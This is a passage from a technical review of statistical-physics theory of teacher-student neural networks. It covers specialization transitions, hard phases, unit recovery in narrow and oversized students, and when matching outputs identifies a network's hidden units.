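Biehl and colleagues tested their theory in simulations with 50 inputs at $\beta=0.8$. In a network of four units, the overlaps formed one cluster at $\tilde\alpha=30$ and two at 60. The low cluster contained about three times as many overlaps as the high one, as expected if each student unit matches one teacher unit and not the other three. Dividing a threshold by $\beta$ gives the number of examples per weight, so at $\beta=0.1$ a threshold of 23.7 would mean 237 examples per weight.

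High temperature makes the calculation easy, but it describes a student that fits its data loosely. Ahr, Biehl and Urbanczik, in *Statistical Physics and Practical Training of Soft-Committee Machines*, used the replica method to extend the analysis of large S-curve networks to any temperature. Lower temperatures are harder because the total $Z$ of the weights $e^{-\beta P\epsilon_t}$ depends on which examples are in the training set, and the theory needs the average of its logarithm. The replica method gets this from the average of $Z^n$, which describes $n$ copies of the student trained on the same examples. Physicists calculate the average for whole numbers $n$ and then let $n$ go to zero. No one has proved that this step is valid in general, although mathematicians have confirmed many of its results by other methods.

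Ahr and colleagues found a discontinuous transition at every temperature. At zero temperature, the typical student switches from the averaged state to perfect generalization at a sample ratio of exactly 1. This makes sense for smooth outputs, because each noiseless label gives an equation for the teacher's weights, and at a ratio of 1 there are as many equations as unknowns. But the averaged state, with its error of 0.0150, stays locally stable at every sample ratio they considered, so training can still end there even when the data completely determine the teacher.

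Ahr and colleagues also ran stochastic gradient descent on a fixed training set, with ten units, 150 inputs and five examples per weight. The runs stalled with training and generalization errors close to the calculated curves, some on the averaged branch and some on the specialized one. For learning rates above about 2, the generalization error could be considerably higher than calculated. They could not convert a learning rate into a temperature, so their theory describes the states in which gradient descent stalls but not how much data it needs to stop stalling.

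### Where ReLU networks differ

Oostwal and colleagues repeated the high-temperature calculation with ReLU units and found a continuous transition for any number of units. The threshold hardly depends on width, with $\tilde\alpha$ rising from about 6.1 for two units to 6.2 for ten and $2\pi\approx6.28$ as the number of units grows to infinity. Before the transition, a large network's error stays at $1/4-1/(2\pi)\approx0.091$, compared with 0.341 for a student with no overlap with its teacher.

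The small-$\Delta$ argument explains why ReLU differs from S-curves. S-curves have no quadratic Hermite term, so the leading benefit of specializing is cubic in $\Delta$. ReLU has a quadratic term, so slight specialization lowers its error by $\Delta^2/(4\pi)$. The penalty for specializing is still $\Delta^2/2$, and the benefit, which is $\tilde\alpha$ times the drop in error, exceeds it once $\tilde\alpha > 2\pi$. The student can then specialize in small steps without crossing a barrier.

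Past the threshold, a ReLU student can go either of two ways. In one state each unit aligns with a teacher unit. In the other each unit points nearly opposite to one, and in the limit of many units the errors of the two states are identical. Oostwal and colleagues explain this by the identity $\max(0,x)=\max(0,-x)+x$. The reversed unit supplies $\max(0,-x)$, and the other units each tilt slightly toward the teacher unit and together supply the missing $x$. Geometrically, the student's vectors can be

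$$J_i=-B_i+\frac{2}{K}\sum_j B_j,$$

which is the teacher's set turned around its own average direction. For $K=2$ this formula just swaps the two units. For large $K$ it gives a student with nearly the teacher's outputs and no unit that points the right way, so even after the transition a low error doesn't establish structural recovery. (In the wide networks that Zhou and colleagues simulated, a mixture of aligned and reversed units left a lasting error.)

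At low temperature, recent calculations disagree about whether the ReLU transition remains continuous. Nwemadji, Pérez Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization performance of narrow one-hidden layer networks in the teacher-student setting*, used the replica method for networks with many hidden units but far more inputs. At $\beta=10$ they found a continuous transition for ReLU, in agreement with Oostwal and colleagues. Near zero temperature they found a jump. For S-curves the transition was discontinuous in both cases. In 2026 Afanah and Rosenow, also using the replica method, found a continuous ReLU transition at every temperature, at a sample ratio of

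$$\alpha_c=\frac{2\pi}{\beta}+\frac{\pi-2}{2}.$$

This gives 1.20 at $\beta=10$ and falls to 0.57 at zero temperature.

The calculations differ mainly in which states they consider. Nwemadji and colleagues include a state they call the memorization branch, in which two students trained on the same examples resemble each other unit by unit but neither resembles the teacher, presumably because both have fitted the same chance features of the training set. As the temperature approaches zero, this state replaces the averaged one as the typical outcome below the threshold, and the student jumps from it to the specialized state. Afanah and Rosenow compare only the averaged and specialized states. They say they did not test whether their solution is stable against less symmetric arrangements of the copies.

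Their own free energy shows why zero temperature is delicate. Setting the specialization toward the teacher to zero and expanding in the agreement between copies shows that the averaged state becomes unstable toward memorization at a sample ratio of about $(1+11/\beta)\,\alpha_c$. At $\beta=10$ this is roughly twice the specialization threshold, so specialization comes well before it. At zero temperature the two thresholds coincide, and an expansion around the averaged state can no longer determine whether the student specializes or memorizes. The models also differ in that Afanah and Rosenow fix the length of each weight vector, whereas Nwemadji and colleagues let it vary and add weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Their results suggest that memorization loses its advantage over the averaged state as the penalty goes to zero. A continuous transition at moderate and high temperature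 is therefore well supported for narrow ReLU networks, but near zero temperature the answer may depend on the penalty.

The teacher's width also matters. In *Unified Description of Learning Dynamics in the Soft Committee Machine*, Afanah and Rosenow (2025) let the teacher's width approach the number of inputs. A narrow teacher gave the usual continuous transition near $2\pi$. When the teacher had a tenth or half as many units as inputs, the error fell smoothly without a sharp transition, and when it had as many units as inputs, the error stayed at a low plateau regardless of the amount of data. Their calculation tracks the sum of a student unit's squared overlaps with all the teacher units. If the teacher has as many perpendicular vectors as there are inputs, that sum is always 1, whichever way the student's vector points, so it doesn't change as the student learns. The sum is also the same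 whether the student's units match the teacher's one for one or are rotated mixtures of them. The missing transition is therefore weak evidence about one-to-one matching in wide networks.

The table gives thresholds as sample ratios. Where $\beta$ appears in a high-temperature result, the formula holds only for small $\beta$.

| Source | Hidden units | Temperature | Transition | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
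| Biehl and colleagues | 2 S-curves | high | continuous, at $23.7/\beta$ | high-temperature limit |
| Biehl and colleagues | 3 or more S-curves | high | discontinuous, at $46.6/\beta$ for 5 units and $69.1/\beta$ for many | high-temperature limit |
| Ahr and colleagues | many S-curves | any | discontinuous, at 1 for zero temperature | replica |
| Oostwal and colleagues | 2 or more ReLUs | high | continuous, at $6.1/\beta$ to $6.3/\beta$ | high-temperature limit |
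| Nwemadji and colleagues | many ReLUs | $\beta=10$ | continuous | replica, with memorization state |
| Nwemadji and colleagues | many ReLUs | near zero | discontinuous | replica, with memorization state |
| Afanah and Rosenow, 2026 | many ReLUs | any | continuous, at $2\pi/\beta+0.57$ | replica, two states |
| Afanah and Rosenow, 2025 | ReLUs, width comparable to inputs | high | no sharp transition | high-temperature limit, truncated expansion |

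Nwemadji and colleagues also tested ordinary gradient descent from random starting weights, in small networks with ten units and 500 inputs. It reached the specialized state, recovering the teacher, at about 2.3 examples per weight for ReLU and 2.5 for S-curves. That is a little more than twice the 1 example per weight that an ideal learner needs. These tests used only one width, so they don't show how that factor grows with width.

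Weight decay can also prevent recovery. In a version with slightly noisy labels, S-curve students specialized at a sample ratio of 1 when their penalty matched the distribution from which the teacher's weights were drawn. A weaker penalty left this threshold unchanged but increased the error at smaller ratios. A stronger penalty raised the threshold, which went to infinity as the penalty grew.

### When the data suffice but algorithms fail

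Studying the best possible learner helps separate the limits of the data from the limits of a training method. This learner, the Bayes-optimal student, is given the distribution from which the teacher's weights were drawn, but not their values, and averages over all the teachers that could have produced the labels. *The committee machine* (Aubin, Maillard and colleagues, 2018) compares it with an efficient algorithm. In the network studied there, each hidden unit outputs only the sign of its total input, and the label is the sign that the majority of units output.

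The algorithm, approximate message passing, keeps an estimate of each teacher weight and its uncertainty. In each round, it uses these to predict the weighted sum inside each teacher unit for every example, compares the predictions with the label, and corrects the estimates. An extra term subtracts the part of each correction that comes from the previous estimate. As the number of inputs grows, a simple recursion gives the exact overlap between the estimates and the teacher after each round.

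That recursion converges to stationary points of the same function whose global maximum describes the Bayes-optimal student. If message passing starts with no information about the teacher, it converges to the averaged state whenever that state is locally stable. This happens even when the specialized state is better, so a metastable averaged state creates a computational limit on recovery.

With two units and Gaussian weights, message passing attains the optimal error, and specialization sets in continuously at 2.04 examples per input, or about one per weight. Runs with 10,000 inputs agreed closely with the recursion. If the teacher's weights can only be $+1$ or $-1$, the data determine the teacher perfectly from 1.54 examples per input, but message passing starts to specialize at 1.58 and generalizes perfectly only from 1.99.

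With many units the gap is much wider. A specialized solution appears at 7.17 examples per weight and becomes optimal at 7.65. The Bayes-optimal error then drops abruptly from a plateau of about 0.28 and continues to decline roughly as 1.25 divided by the number of examples per weight, which gives about 0.01 at 100 examples per weight. Message passing still has an error of 0.28 there, and Aubin and colleagues concluded that it remains at that level until the number of examples reaches the order of $NK^2$. Physicists call a range the hard phase when the data suffice for recovery but no known efficient algorithm achieves it. The upper end of this range scales with $K$ in the same way as the point where the averaged state disappears in Biehl and colleagues' calculation.

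These claims are not equally well established. Aubin and colleagues proved the replica formula for their model, but the proof relies on a technical assumption that they could not establish. Earlier mathematical work proved that the recursion tracks message passing. The thresholds for many units come from solving the replica formula with a symmetric form for the overlaps. The claim that no other efficient algorithm would do better is a conjecture based on experience with similar problems. Aubin and colleagues expected the gap to prompt better algorithms, as gaps in other problems had.

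The hard phase also depends on the hidden units' activation function. Nwemadji and colleagues kept the sign function at the output but gave the hidden units smooth or ReLU activations. The specialized state then always dominated when the number of training examples was proportional to the number of weights. The transition away from the averaged state was continuous and happened with fewer examples, in proportion to the number of inputs.

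### Wide and deep networks

Modern networks are much wider than a committee with a handful of units. Barbier, Camilli and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical physics of deep learning*, study networks with one or more hidden layers, each about as wide as the input. With $d$ inputs, the number of weights and the number of examples $n$ both grow as $d^2$. They note that large language models are in a comparable regime, because the most efficient training runs increase parameters and training tokens in equal proportion. The student is Bayes-optimal and has the teacher's architecture.

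With one hidden layer, this much data determines the linear part of the teacher's function perfectly. The student can also learn about the quadratic part without identifying any teacher unit, as in the collective stage of Zhou and colleagues' training runs. The higher-degree parts act like random noise on the labels until the student recovers some individual weights.

The result is a threshold in $n/d^2$. Below it, the best possible student is a quadratic approximation of the teacher. Barbier and colleagues call this the universal phase because the error doesn't depend on the detailed distribution of the teacher's first-layer weights. This student only imitates the teacher, but it does so fairly well and outperforms kernel methods, which fit only an output layer on top of fixed features. Above the threshold, student units begin to align with individual teacher units, and the student can use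 information from the higher-degree parts of the function. The units align together if all the teacher's output weights are equal; otherwise, those with larger output weights align first.

A comparison with random-feature models, which train only the output layer and leave the hidden weights random, shows the gain. Barbier and colleagues sampled Bayesian students with 150 inputs and 75 hidden units, or about 11,000 weights, and started the sampling close to the teacher so that it would find the best solution. With enough data, these students had lower errors than random-feature models with about 34,000 trainable weights. Only someone who already has the teacher's weights can start there, so the experiment confirms that the data allow these lower errors but doesn't show that training can reach them.

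In networks with several hidden layers, each layer has its own transition. The layer nearest the input specializes with the least data and deeper layers need more, so deeper teachers are harder to recover. This order makes sense because a second-layer unit's weights refer to particular first-layer units and are hard to interpret until those units have been identified. A student might therefore match its teacher's first layer but only approximate the second. With two hidden layers of tanh units, the student can partly learn the product of the two weight matrices with less data than it needs to learn either matrix separately. These results describe what changes as the amount of data grows, since an equilibrium calculation doesn't describe the order of events during training.

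Barbier and colleagues then tried several practical methods on networks with one or two hidden layers, including Monte Carlo sampling, an extended message-passing algorithm and ADAM, a widely used form of gradient descent. Whether these methods found the specialized solution depended on the teacher. When its output weights took only a few discrete values, the algorithms tended to stay in unspecialized states even where the data favoured specialization. The equations also have solutions for these unspecialized states, and those solutions predicted the trapped algorithms' errors well. Barbier and colleagues argue that, for many teachers, the time needed to specialize grows exponentially with $d$. Their evidence for this hard phase is mainly experimental and does not prove that it exists.

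The theory relies on the replica method and tools from random-matrix theory. Its central hypothesis is that, for the same new input, the outputs of the teacher and several independently sampled students follow a joint Gaussian distribution. Simulations with 300 inputs supported this, and there is a partial proof for one special kind of activation function. The results for deeper networks cover fewer activation functions. With two hidden layers, the function must have no constant or quadratic part, which allows tanh. With three or more, it must also have no linear part, which excludes the standard choices.

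The wide student networks of Zhou and colleagues specialized under ordinary gradient descent, but they received a fresh example at every step, and the number they needed grew faster than the square of the width. Barbier and colleagues allow only about $d^2$ examples, with the width proportional to $d$. This specialization and the exponential training time can both hold if $d^2$ examples are enough to identify the teacher's units in principle but gradient descent needs more to find them.

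## Which teacher units are recovered when units or network sizes differ

When all teacher units affect the output equally, the student recovers them at about the same data threshold. When some units affect the output more than others, the student recovers the strong ones first and may never recover the weak ones. A student with too few units cannot match every teacher unit, while extra units can help or hurt.

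### Strong and weak teacher units

Nguyen and Barbier (2026), in *Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks*, calculated which units a Bayes-optimal student can recover from a given amount of data. Their teacher labels inputs by

$$y=\sum_{i=1}^{k}v_i\,\sigma(w_i\cdot x)+\sqrt{\Delta}\,z,$$

where $z$ is random noise with variance one, so the label noise has variance $\Delta$. The $k$ weight vectors $w_i$ are perpendicular and have length one. The output weights $v_i$ run from large to small, and their squares add up to one. The number of units is proportional to the number of inputs $d$, and there are $n$ examples.

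The calculation singles out one unit and treats everything the student doesn't know about the other units as extra noise. The variance of this extra noise is the student's own mean squared error $\varepsilon$. Unit $i$ therefore has a signal-to-noise ratio of

$$\mathrm{snr}_i=\frac{n}{d}\,\frac{v_i^2}{\Delta+\varepsilon},$$

and the student can recover it only if this ratio exceeds a threshold $\lambda_\sigma$, which depends on the activation function alone. Because the output weight is squared, a unit with half the output weight needs about four times as many examples.

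The student's overlap with a unit jumps at the threshold. It is the value of $q$ between 0 and 1 that maximizes

$$\mathrm{snr}_i\,g_\sigma(q)+q+\ln(1-q),$$

where $g_\sigma(q)$ is the average product of the outputs of two units with overlap $q$. The first term measures how much a better match improves the fit. The other two terms are a penalty for the scarcity of closely matching weight vectors. The student learns the linear part of the teacher from far fewer examples, so that part drops out. For S-curves, that leaves a cubic benefit against a quadratic penalty, so a slight overlap never pays, just as with equal units.

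For example, take the activation function $\sigma(z)=(z^3-3z)/\sqrt6$, for which $g_\sigma(q)=q^3$ exactly. The best overlap is zero until the signal-to-noise ratio reaches 1.456, and then it jumps to 0.645. The overlaps determine the error through

$$\varepsilon=\sum_i v_i^2\,[g_\sigma(1)-g_\sigma(q_i)],$$

so each recovered unit lowers the error and slightly raises the signal-to-noise ratio of all the others. As the data grow, the units cross the threshold one after another and the error falls in steps.

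Nguyen and Barbier call the number of units above the threshold the effective width, $k_c$. Suppose the output weights follow the power law $v_i \propto 1/i$. The tenth unit then has a hundredth of the first unit's squared output weight, so recovering it takes about a hundred times as much data. Quadrupling the data doubles the number of recoverable units. The table gives solutions to the equations above for a teacher with 100 units, the cubic activation function, and label noise with the same variance as the teacher's output.

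| Examples per first-layer weight | Recoverable units | Error as a share of the teacher's output variance |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12 | 0.075 |
| 16 | 25 | 0.034 |
| 64 | 51 | 0.014 |
| 256 | 100 | 0.0039 |
| 1,024 | 100 | 0.00098 |

For output weights proportional to $i^{-\beta}$ with $\beta>1/2$, the effective width grows as $(n/d)^{1/(2\beta)}$. Each recovered unit adds an error of order $d/n$, because the student must estimate its $d$ weights from $n$ examples, and each unrecovered unit $j$ adds an error of order $v_j^2$. The total error therefore falls as $n^{1/(2\beta)-1}$ while the student is still recovering new units, and as $1/n$ once it has recovered them all, at around $k^{2\beta}d$ examples. If the output weights fall exponentially instead, each quadrupling of the data adds a fixed number of recovered units.

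The derivation is heuristic. In simulations with 100 units and 200 inputs, the overlaps and errors agreed with the predictions. But the sampler started with the first $k_c$ units already at the teacher's weights, so the simulations did not test the predicted effective width. The theory also requires an activation function with no quadratic part, which excludes ReLU. For a single ReLU unit, the overlap grows without any transition. Nguyen and Barbier expect the power laws to hold for ReLU networks anyway.

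These results describe what the data permit, and gradient training tends to recover units in the same order. Saad and Solla found that when the teacher is graded, meaning its units differ in relevance, the student escapes the symmetric plateau in steps, starting with the most relevant unit. *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks* (2025) proves a similar result for wide teachers with perpendicular weight vectors and unit strengths that follow a power law with exponent $\beta$. At a given learning rate, the training time needed to recover the $p$-th strongest unit grows as $p^\beta$. Each unit has its own plateau and sudden drop in error, but the drops of many units add up to a smooth learning curve.

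Tian (2019), in *Student Specialization in Deep Rectified Networks With Finite Width and Input Dimension*, reached a similar conclusion for ReLU networks without assuming Gaussian inputs. The analysis asks how small the training gradient must be before it guarantees a match. For a two-layer network, some student unit points within a small angle $\theta$ of teacher unit $j$ if the gradient reaching the hidden layer is at most

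$$\frac{\alpha_{kj}}{5H^{3/2}\sqrt d}\,\theta$$

on every training input. Here $H$ is the total number of hidden units in the two networks, and $\alpha_{kj}$ is the scalar product of the output weights of teacher unit $j$ and a student unit $k$. A teacher unit with a tenth of the output weight needs a gradient ten times smaller. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, so it doesn't prove that students match weak units late.

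In experiments, Tian gave 20 teacher units strengths proportional to $1/j^p$ and counted a unit as matched when its correlation with some student unit exceeded 0.95. Students matched the strong units quickly but took far longer to match the weak ones. When the strengths were very unequal, many weak units were still unmatched after 100 passes through the data. A student whose training stopped early would therefore recover the teacher's strong units but not its weak ones.

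Recovery depends on the training data as well as on output weight. Tian's theorem requires enough training inputs near the teacher unit's boundary, where its total input is zero and the ReLU switches on, and some student unit must be active on those inputs. If the boundary lies outside the training data, the unit is either off for every training input and contributes nothing, or on for all of them and contributes a linear function that other units can supply.

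Students are generally slowest to recover, or never recover, the units that have little effect on the teacher's outputs on the training inputs. This can happen because a unit's output weight is small or because the unit behaves linearly on all the training inputs. In the second case, the unit may have a large effect on other inputs, so a student that lacks it can imitate the teacher well on the training inputs without achieving functional recovery.

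### Students with too few units

When the student has $K$ units and the teacher has $M>K$ equally strong ones, some teacher units must go without a match. In Saad and Solla's solution for soft committee machines with S-curve units, each student unit still specializes to one teacher unit, but it also keeps a small overlap with every unmatched one. With $L=M-K$ missing units and a small learning rate, the final overlaps are approximately

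$$R=1-\frac{6\sqrt3-3}{8}\frac{L}{K^2}\Big(1-\frac1K\Big),\quad S=\Big(1-\frac{\sqrt3}{6}\Big)\frac{L}{K^3},\quad U=\frac1K\Big(1-\frac{1}{2K^2}\Big).$$

$R$ is a student unit's overlap with its own teacher unit, $S$ its overlap with teacher units that other student units match, and $U$ its overlap with the unmatched ones. The error that remains is

$$\epsilon_g^*=\frac{L}{24\pi K^2}\Big[4K^2(\pi-3)+4K(2\sqrt3-3)+1\Big],$$

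which is proportional to the number of missing units.

For a student with ten units and a teacher with twelve, the formulas give $R=0.983$, $S=0.001$, $U=0.100$ and an error of 0.020. A student that matched ten units perfectly and ignored the other two would have an error of 0.333, so the small overlaps $U$ remove about 94 per cent of the error from the missing units. Each student unit carries a tenth of each missing vector, and together the ten units reproduce the linear part of the missing units' outputs.

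When $K$ is large, the error per missing unit tends to $(\pi-3)/(6\pi)\approx0.0075$, which is 4.5 per cent of the error from leaving the unit out. The share is the same on the symmetric plateau of a large network, for the same reason. A student can thus recover most of the teacher's units and only imitate the rest.

The solution changes if the student can also train its output weights. In *Should Under-parameterized Student Networks Copy or Average Teacher Weights?*, Şimşek, Bendjeddou and colleagues (2023) studied arrangements in which some student units copy one teacher unit each and others average a group of them. For S-curve units and a teacher whose units all have equal strength and perpendicular vectors, they proved that these arrangements are stationary points, where the gradient is zero. In the best of these arrangements, all but one of the student units copy one teacher unit each,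 and the last averages the remaining teacher units.

In their simulations, gradient descent with very small steps always reached the best copy-and-average arrangement when the student had fewer than about 46 per cent as many units as the teacher. Above about 60 per cent, every student unit instead approximately copied a different teacher unit. Between these limits, the outcome depended on the random starting weights. With a teacher of 100 units, a student of 40 would copy 39 and average the other 61, while a student of 70 would approximately copy 70 and leave 30 unmatched. The results for ReLU were similar, though the copies were less exact.

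Both results assume equally strong teacher units, so only the starting weights determine which ones the student copies. When the units differ in strength, a narrow student has the lowest error if it copies the strong ones. In Nguyen and Barbier's power-law setting, a student of width $k_s$ below the effective width then has an error proportional to $k_s^{1-2\beta}$. For $\beta=1$, doubling the student's width halves its error.

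### Students with more units than they need

When the labels are noisy, surplus units can do harm. Goldt and colleagues calculated the final error of S-curve students whose output weights are fixed at one. For a small learning rate $\eta$ and label noise of variance $\Delta$, it is

$$\epsilon_g^*\approx\frac{\eta\Delta}{2\pi}\Big(K-M+\frac{M}{\sqrt3}\Big).$$

A surplus unit adds $\sqrt3\approx1.7$ times as much error as a matched one. Label noise disturbs the weights of both kinds of unit by the same amount, but a matched unit is more often on the flat parts of its activation curve, where the disturbance changes its output less. With a four-unit teacher, increasing the student from four units to eight multiplies the final error by 2.7. Weight decay did not help in any of the experiments, and the error grew with width in the same way when the inputs were images of handwritten digits. With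 a small training set, however, students with more units than the teacher had the lowest error.

Extra units can also reduce the error if the output weights are trainable. S-curve students then use several units to represent the same teacher unit. In one run with five student units and two teacher units, two student units specialized to one teacher unit and three to the other. The output weights within each group summed to roughly the teacher unit's output weight. Each group therefore averages several noisy estimates of the same teacher unit, and the noise partly cancels. With a single teacher unit, the final error is inversely proportional to the number of student units. Very wide students did not always reach such a low error, because they could stall on a long plateau with their units unevenly divided among the teacher's.

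ReLU students behaved differently in the same study. Extra units increased the error when the output weights were fixed and made no difference when both layers learned. With fixed output weights, student units also showed no clear one-to-one match with teacher units, since a different set of ReLU units can easily reproduce a sum of ReLU units. But Tian found matched units in oversized ReLU students. The unmatched units had output weights close to zero, so removing them would change the output little. The two results are compatible because Tian used noiseless labels, and the theorem requires a nearly zero gradient on every training input, which noisy labels rule out.

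Extra width also makes the teacher's units easier to find. A student with exactly as many units as the teacher can fit it perfectly in principle, but in Tian's experiments such students got stuck despite long training, while wider students matched more of the teacher's units. Each extra student unit is another chance to match a teacher unit that the others missed.

This advantage can disappear when the labels are noisy and data are scarce. Nguyen and Barbier trained students with ADAM on a teacher with 100 units and power-law output weights. With two examples per weight, the test error fell as they widened the student up to a critical width and then rose, so a narrower student had a lower error than one with all 100 units. They attribute the rise to units beyond the effective width, which have no recoverable teacher unit to match and therefore fit noise, including the outputs of teacher units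 too weak to recover.

Even with the most data tested, students trained with ADAM failed to recover about 5 per cent of the teacher's units, the weakest ones. This could be due to a hard phase or to the training procedure, and the experiments don't distinguish between the two.

### Finding the teacher's units by comparing students

An oversized student may contain every teacher unit and still be hard to interpret, because it also contains duplicates and units that cancel one another. To find the teacher units, Martinelli, Şimşek and colleagues (2023), in *Expand-and-Cluster*, train several students from different starting weights. Units that copy the teacher should recur across students, while the surplus units should point in different directions each time.

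The method first widens the student until training brings its error close to zero, then trains several students of that width. It pools their first-layer units and clusters them by weight vector. It discards small or poorly aligned clusters and replaces each remaining cluster with a single unit. To recover a deeper teacher, it keeps the reconstructed layer and trains new students on that layer's outputs, because the higher layers of the original students align with the teacher only at extremely low error. Finally, it trains the whole reconstructed network a little further.

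Martinelli and colleagues tested recovery on 150 deliberately difficult teachers with two to eight hidden units. Many of these units had parallel boundaries, whereas random weight vectors tend to be perpendicular and easy to tell apart. For one teacher with four units, none of 20 students with four units reached zero error. With students at least twice as wide, the method recovered all four units and reached zero error. Students four times as wide as the teacher led to a correct reconstruction for 118 of the 150 teachers, and 111 of those reconstructions also had exactly the right number of units. Recovery was hardest when the teacher had many units per input.

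Reconstruction also worked on networks trained on images. A teacher with 256 hidden units, trained on handwritten digits, yielded a reconstruction with about 258 units, whose weight vectors were almost perfectly aligned with the teacher's. The students did not need the teacher's training images. When they learned from a digit classifier's outputs on pictures of clothing, the reconstruction of its 64 units was about as accurate and had 11 per cent too many units. The reconstruction of one ReLU teacher trained on CIFAR-10 had nearly twice as many units as the original.

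These experiments show that training on outputs can recover the structure of teachers that learned from real data, as well as teachers with random weights. The students need the teacher's probabilities or raw scores, not just its top answer, and they have to be trained to a far lower error than good imitation requires. Martinelli and colleagues attribute the small scale of their results mainly to the computation this training requires. In their comparison, ordinary pruning, which removes weights or units from a trained network, did not recover the teacher. It left either too many units or too large an error.

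### Very wide networks that fit without learning features

If extra width helps training find the teacher's units, one might expect an extremely wide student to recover all of them. Under a common choice of scaling, it recovers none. When a network has enough units, a tiny change in each one is enough to fit the training data. Its weights $\theta$ then stay so close to their starting values $\theta_0$ that its output is almost exactly

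$$f(x;\theta)\approx f(x;\theta_0)+(\theta-\theta_0)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0).$$

The gradients on the right depend only on the random starting weights, so they act as a fixed set of features, and training only changes how the network combines them. In this setting, called the lazy regime, the network behaves like a kernel method, as Zhou and colleagues note. It can fit every training label, but its hidden units hardly move toward the teacher's.

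A random unit is also unlikely to match a teacher unit by chance. With 784 inputs and all vectors scaled to length one, the best of a million random vectors has an overlap of only about 0.17 with a given teacher vector. The lazy student is therefore an extreme case of imitation without structural recovery, and its units never specialize during training.

Width alone does not cause this, because the behavior of very wide networks also depends strongly on how their weights and outputs are scaled, as Goldt and colleagues point out. Under the mean-field scaling, the hidden units of an infinitely wide network do move and learn features. Networks about as wide as their input lie between these very wide networks and the narrow committee machines. In the ones Zhou and colleagues trained, a fraction of the student's units specialized at the transition, and even those could match the teacher's units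 imperfectly at first. Recovery in such a network can therefore be partial even when all the teacher's units are equally strong.

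## When matching outputs force matching internals

Functional recovery, where the student computes the same function as its teacher, is a much stronger condition than imitation. In some networks it forces the student's hidden units to match the teacher's, but in others the units can differ completely, however many examples the student is trained on. A teacher is identifiable if the available outputs determine its weights, up to changes that leave the function the same.

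### Tanh networks

Consider a network with one input $x$ and one layer of tanh units, whose S-shaped activation resembles the one Saad and Solla used. Its output is

$$f(x)=d+\sum_{i=1}^{h}a_i\tanh(b_ix+c_i),$$

where $b_i$ is a unit's incoming weight, $c_i$ is its bias (a constant added to its total), $a_i$ is its output weight and $d$ is a constant added to the output. In 1992 Sussmann proved that two such networks can agree on every input only if their units are the same up to order and sign, provided that neither network has a redundant unit. The sign is free because tanh is an odd function, so reversing the signs of $a_i$, $b_i$ and $c_i$ together leaves the unit's contribution unchanged. A network with five units therefore has $2^5\times5!=3{,}840$ equivalent settings. With output weights fixed at one, as in a soft committee machine, only the order is free.

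*Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks* (Farrugia-Roberts, 2023) lists the ways a unit can be redundant. Its output weight may be zero, so it contributes nothing, or its incoming weight may be zero, so it contributes only a constant. Its incoming weight and bias may also equal those of another unit, or be their exact negatives, so one unit could replace both. A network with random weights almost never has a redundant unit. But training does not pick weights at random, as Farrugia-Roberts points out, and an oversized student often ends up with several copies of the same teacher unit. The output then depends only on the sum of the copies' output weights, so a continuous range of students computes the same function.

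Fefferman and Markel's *Recovering a Feed-Forward Net From Its Output* extended the result to any number of layers. They assume that no weight or bias is zero, that the biases within a layer differ in absolute value, and that the ratio of two weights leaving the same unit is never a fraction with a denominator below a certain bound. Almost all networks satisfy these conditions. If two networks satisfy them and have the same outputs, they must have the same number of layers, the same number of units in each layer and the same weights, up to order and sign.

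Their proof treats the input $t$ as a complex number. The activation they use, $\tanh(x/2)$, becomes infinite at every odd multiple of $\pi i$. A first-layer unit whose total is $wt+\theta$ therefore becomes infinite at the points

$$t=\frac{(2m+1)\pi i-\theta}{w},\qquad m=0,\pm1,\pm2,\ldots$$

The points where a first-layer unit becomes infinite are evenly spaced. Their spacing gives the weight $w$ up to sign, and their position then gives the bias $\theta$. Near each of these points, the total input to a second-layer unit grows without limit and crosses infinitely many odd multiples of $\pi i$, so the second layer's infinities accumulate there. Each further layer adds another level of accumulation. The number of levels gives the network's depth, and the pattern at each level gives one layer's weights.

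Fefferman (1994) published the full proof in *Reconstructing a neural net from its output*. In *Affine Symmetries and Neural Network Identifiability*, Vlačić and Bölcskei (2020) later settled the question for tanh networks of any architecture and found that all the freedom in the internals comes from the identity $\tanh(t)=-\tanh(-t)$. So when neither a tanh teacher nor its student has redundant units, functional recovery implies structural recovery.

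### Networks with the same outputs and different units

Linear units are the simplest counterexample. Suppose that a network computes $x+2y$ with one hidden unit that passes on $x$, another that passes on $y$, and output weights of 1 and 2. A second network could have units that pass on $x+y$ and $y$, with output weights of 1 and 1, and it would give the same output on every input. In general, if $W$ holds the hidden units' weights and $V$ the output weights, then

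$$VW=(VA^{-1})(AW)$$

for any invertible matrix $A$. The outputs determine only the product, so the hidden units can be any invertible mixture of the teacher's. (Reward functions have a comparable ambiguity, since different ones can lead to the same behaviour.)

A network needs non-linear units to rule out such mixtures, but not every kind of non-linearity does so. Take two units that square their totals. The identity

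$$x^2+y^2=\Big(\frac{x+y}{\sqrt2}\Big)^2+\Big(\frac{x-y}{\sqrt2}\Big)^2$$

describes two networks that agree everywhere although their weight vectors differ by 45 degrees. Any other angle would work too. This is why Nguyen and Barbier and Barbier and colleagues describe wide networks of squared units as unable to recover a teacher's weights. More data cannot help, because even the ideal student has no information that would favour one rotation over another.

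If the units raise their inputs to the fourth power instead of squaring them, rotating the pair changes the output. On the input $x=1$, $y=0$, the original pair outputs $1$, while the rotated pair outputs $\tfrac14+\tfrac14=\tfrac12$. The higher-degree parts of an activation function therefore make individual units identifiable. The same parts drive specialization in the wide networks studied by Zhou and colleagues.

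### ReLU networks

Multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias by any $c>0$ and dividing its output weights by $c$ leaves its contribution unchanged, since $\max(0,cz)=c\max(0,z)$. This rescaling changes the length of a weight vector but not its direction, so units can still be matched across networks. Other ReLU networks compute the same function but differ in ways that make their units harder to match.

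*A Complete Symmetry Classification of Shallow ReLU Networks* (2026) gives a pair of networks with three hidden units each. Writing $\sigma(z)$ for $\max(0,z)$, and $x$ and $y$ for the two components of the input, their outputs are

$$\sigma(-x-1)+\sigma(-y-1)+\sigma(x+y-2)-6$$

and

$$\sigma(x+1)+\sigma(y+1)+\sigma(2-x-y)-10.$$

Every unit in the second network points in the opposite direction to its counterpart in the first, but the two networks give equal outputs on every input. This is because reversing a ReLU unit changes its output by exactly its total, the same identity that underlies Oostwal and colleagues' reversed students. Here the three totals add up to $-4$ for every input, and the constants $-6$ and $-10$ offset this change.

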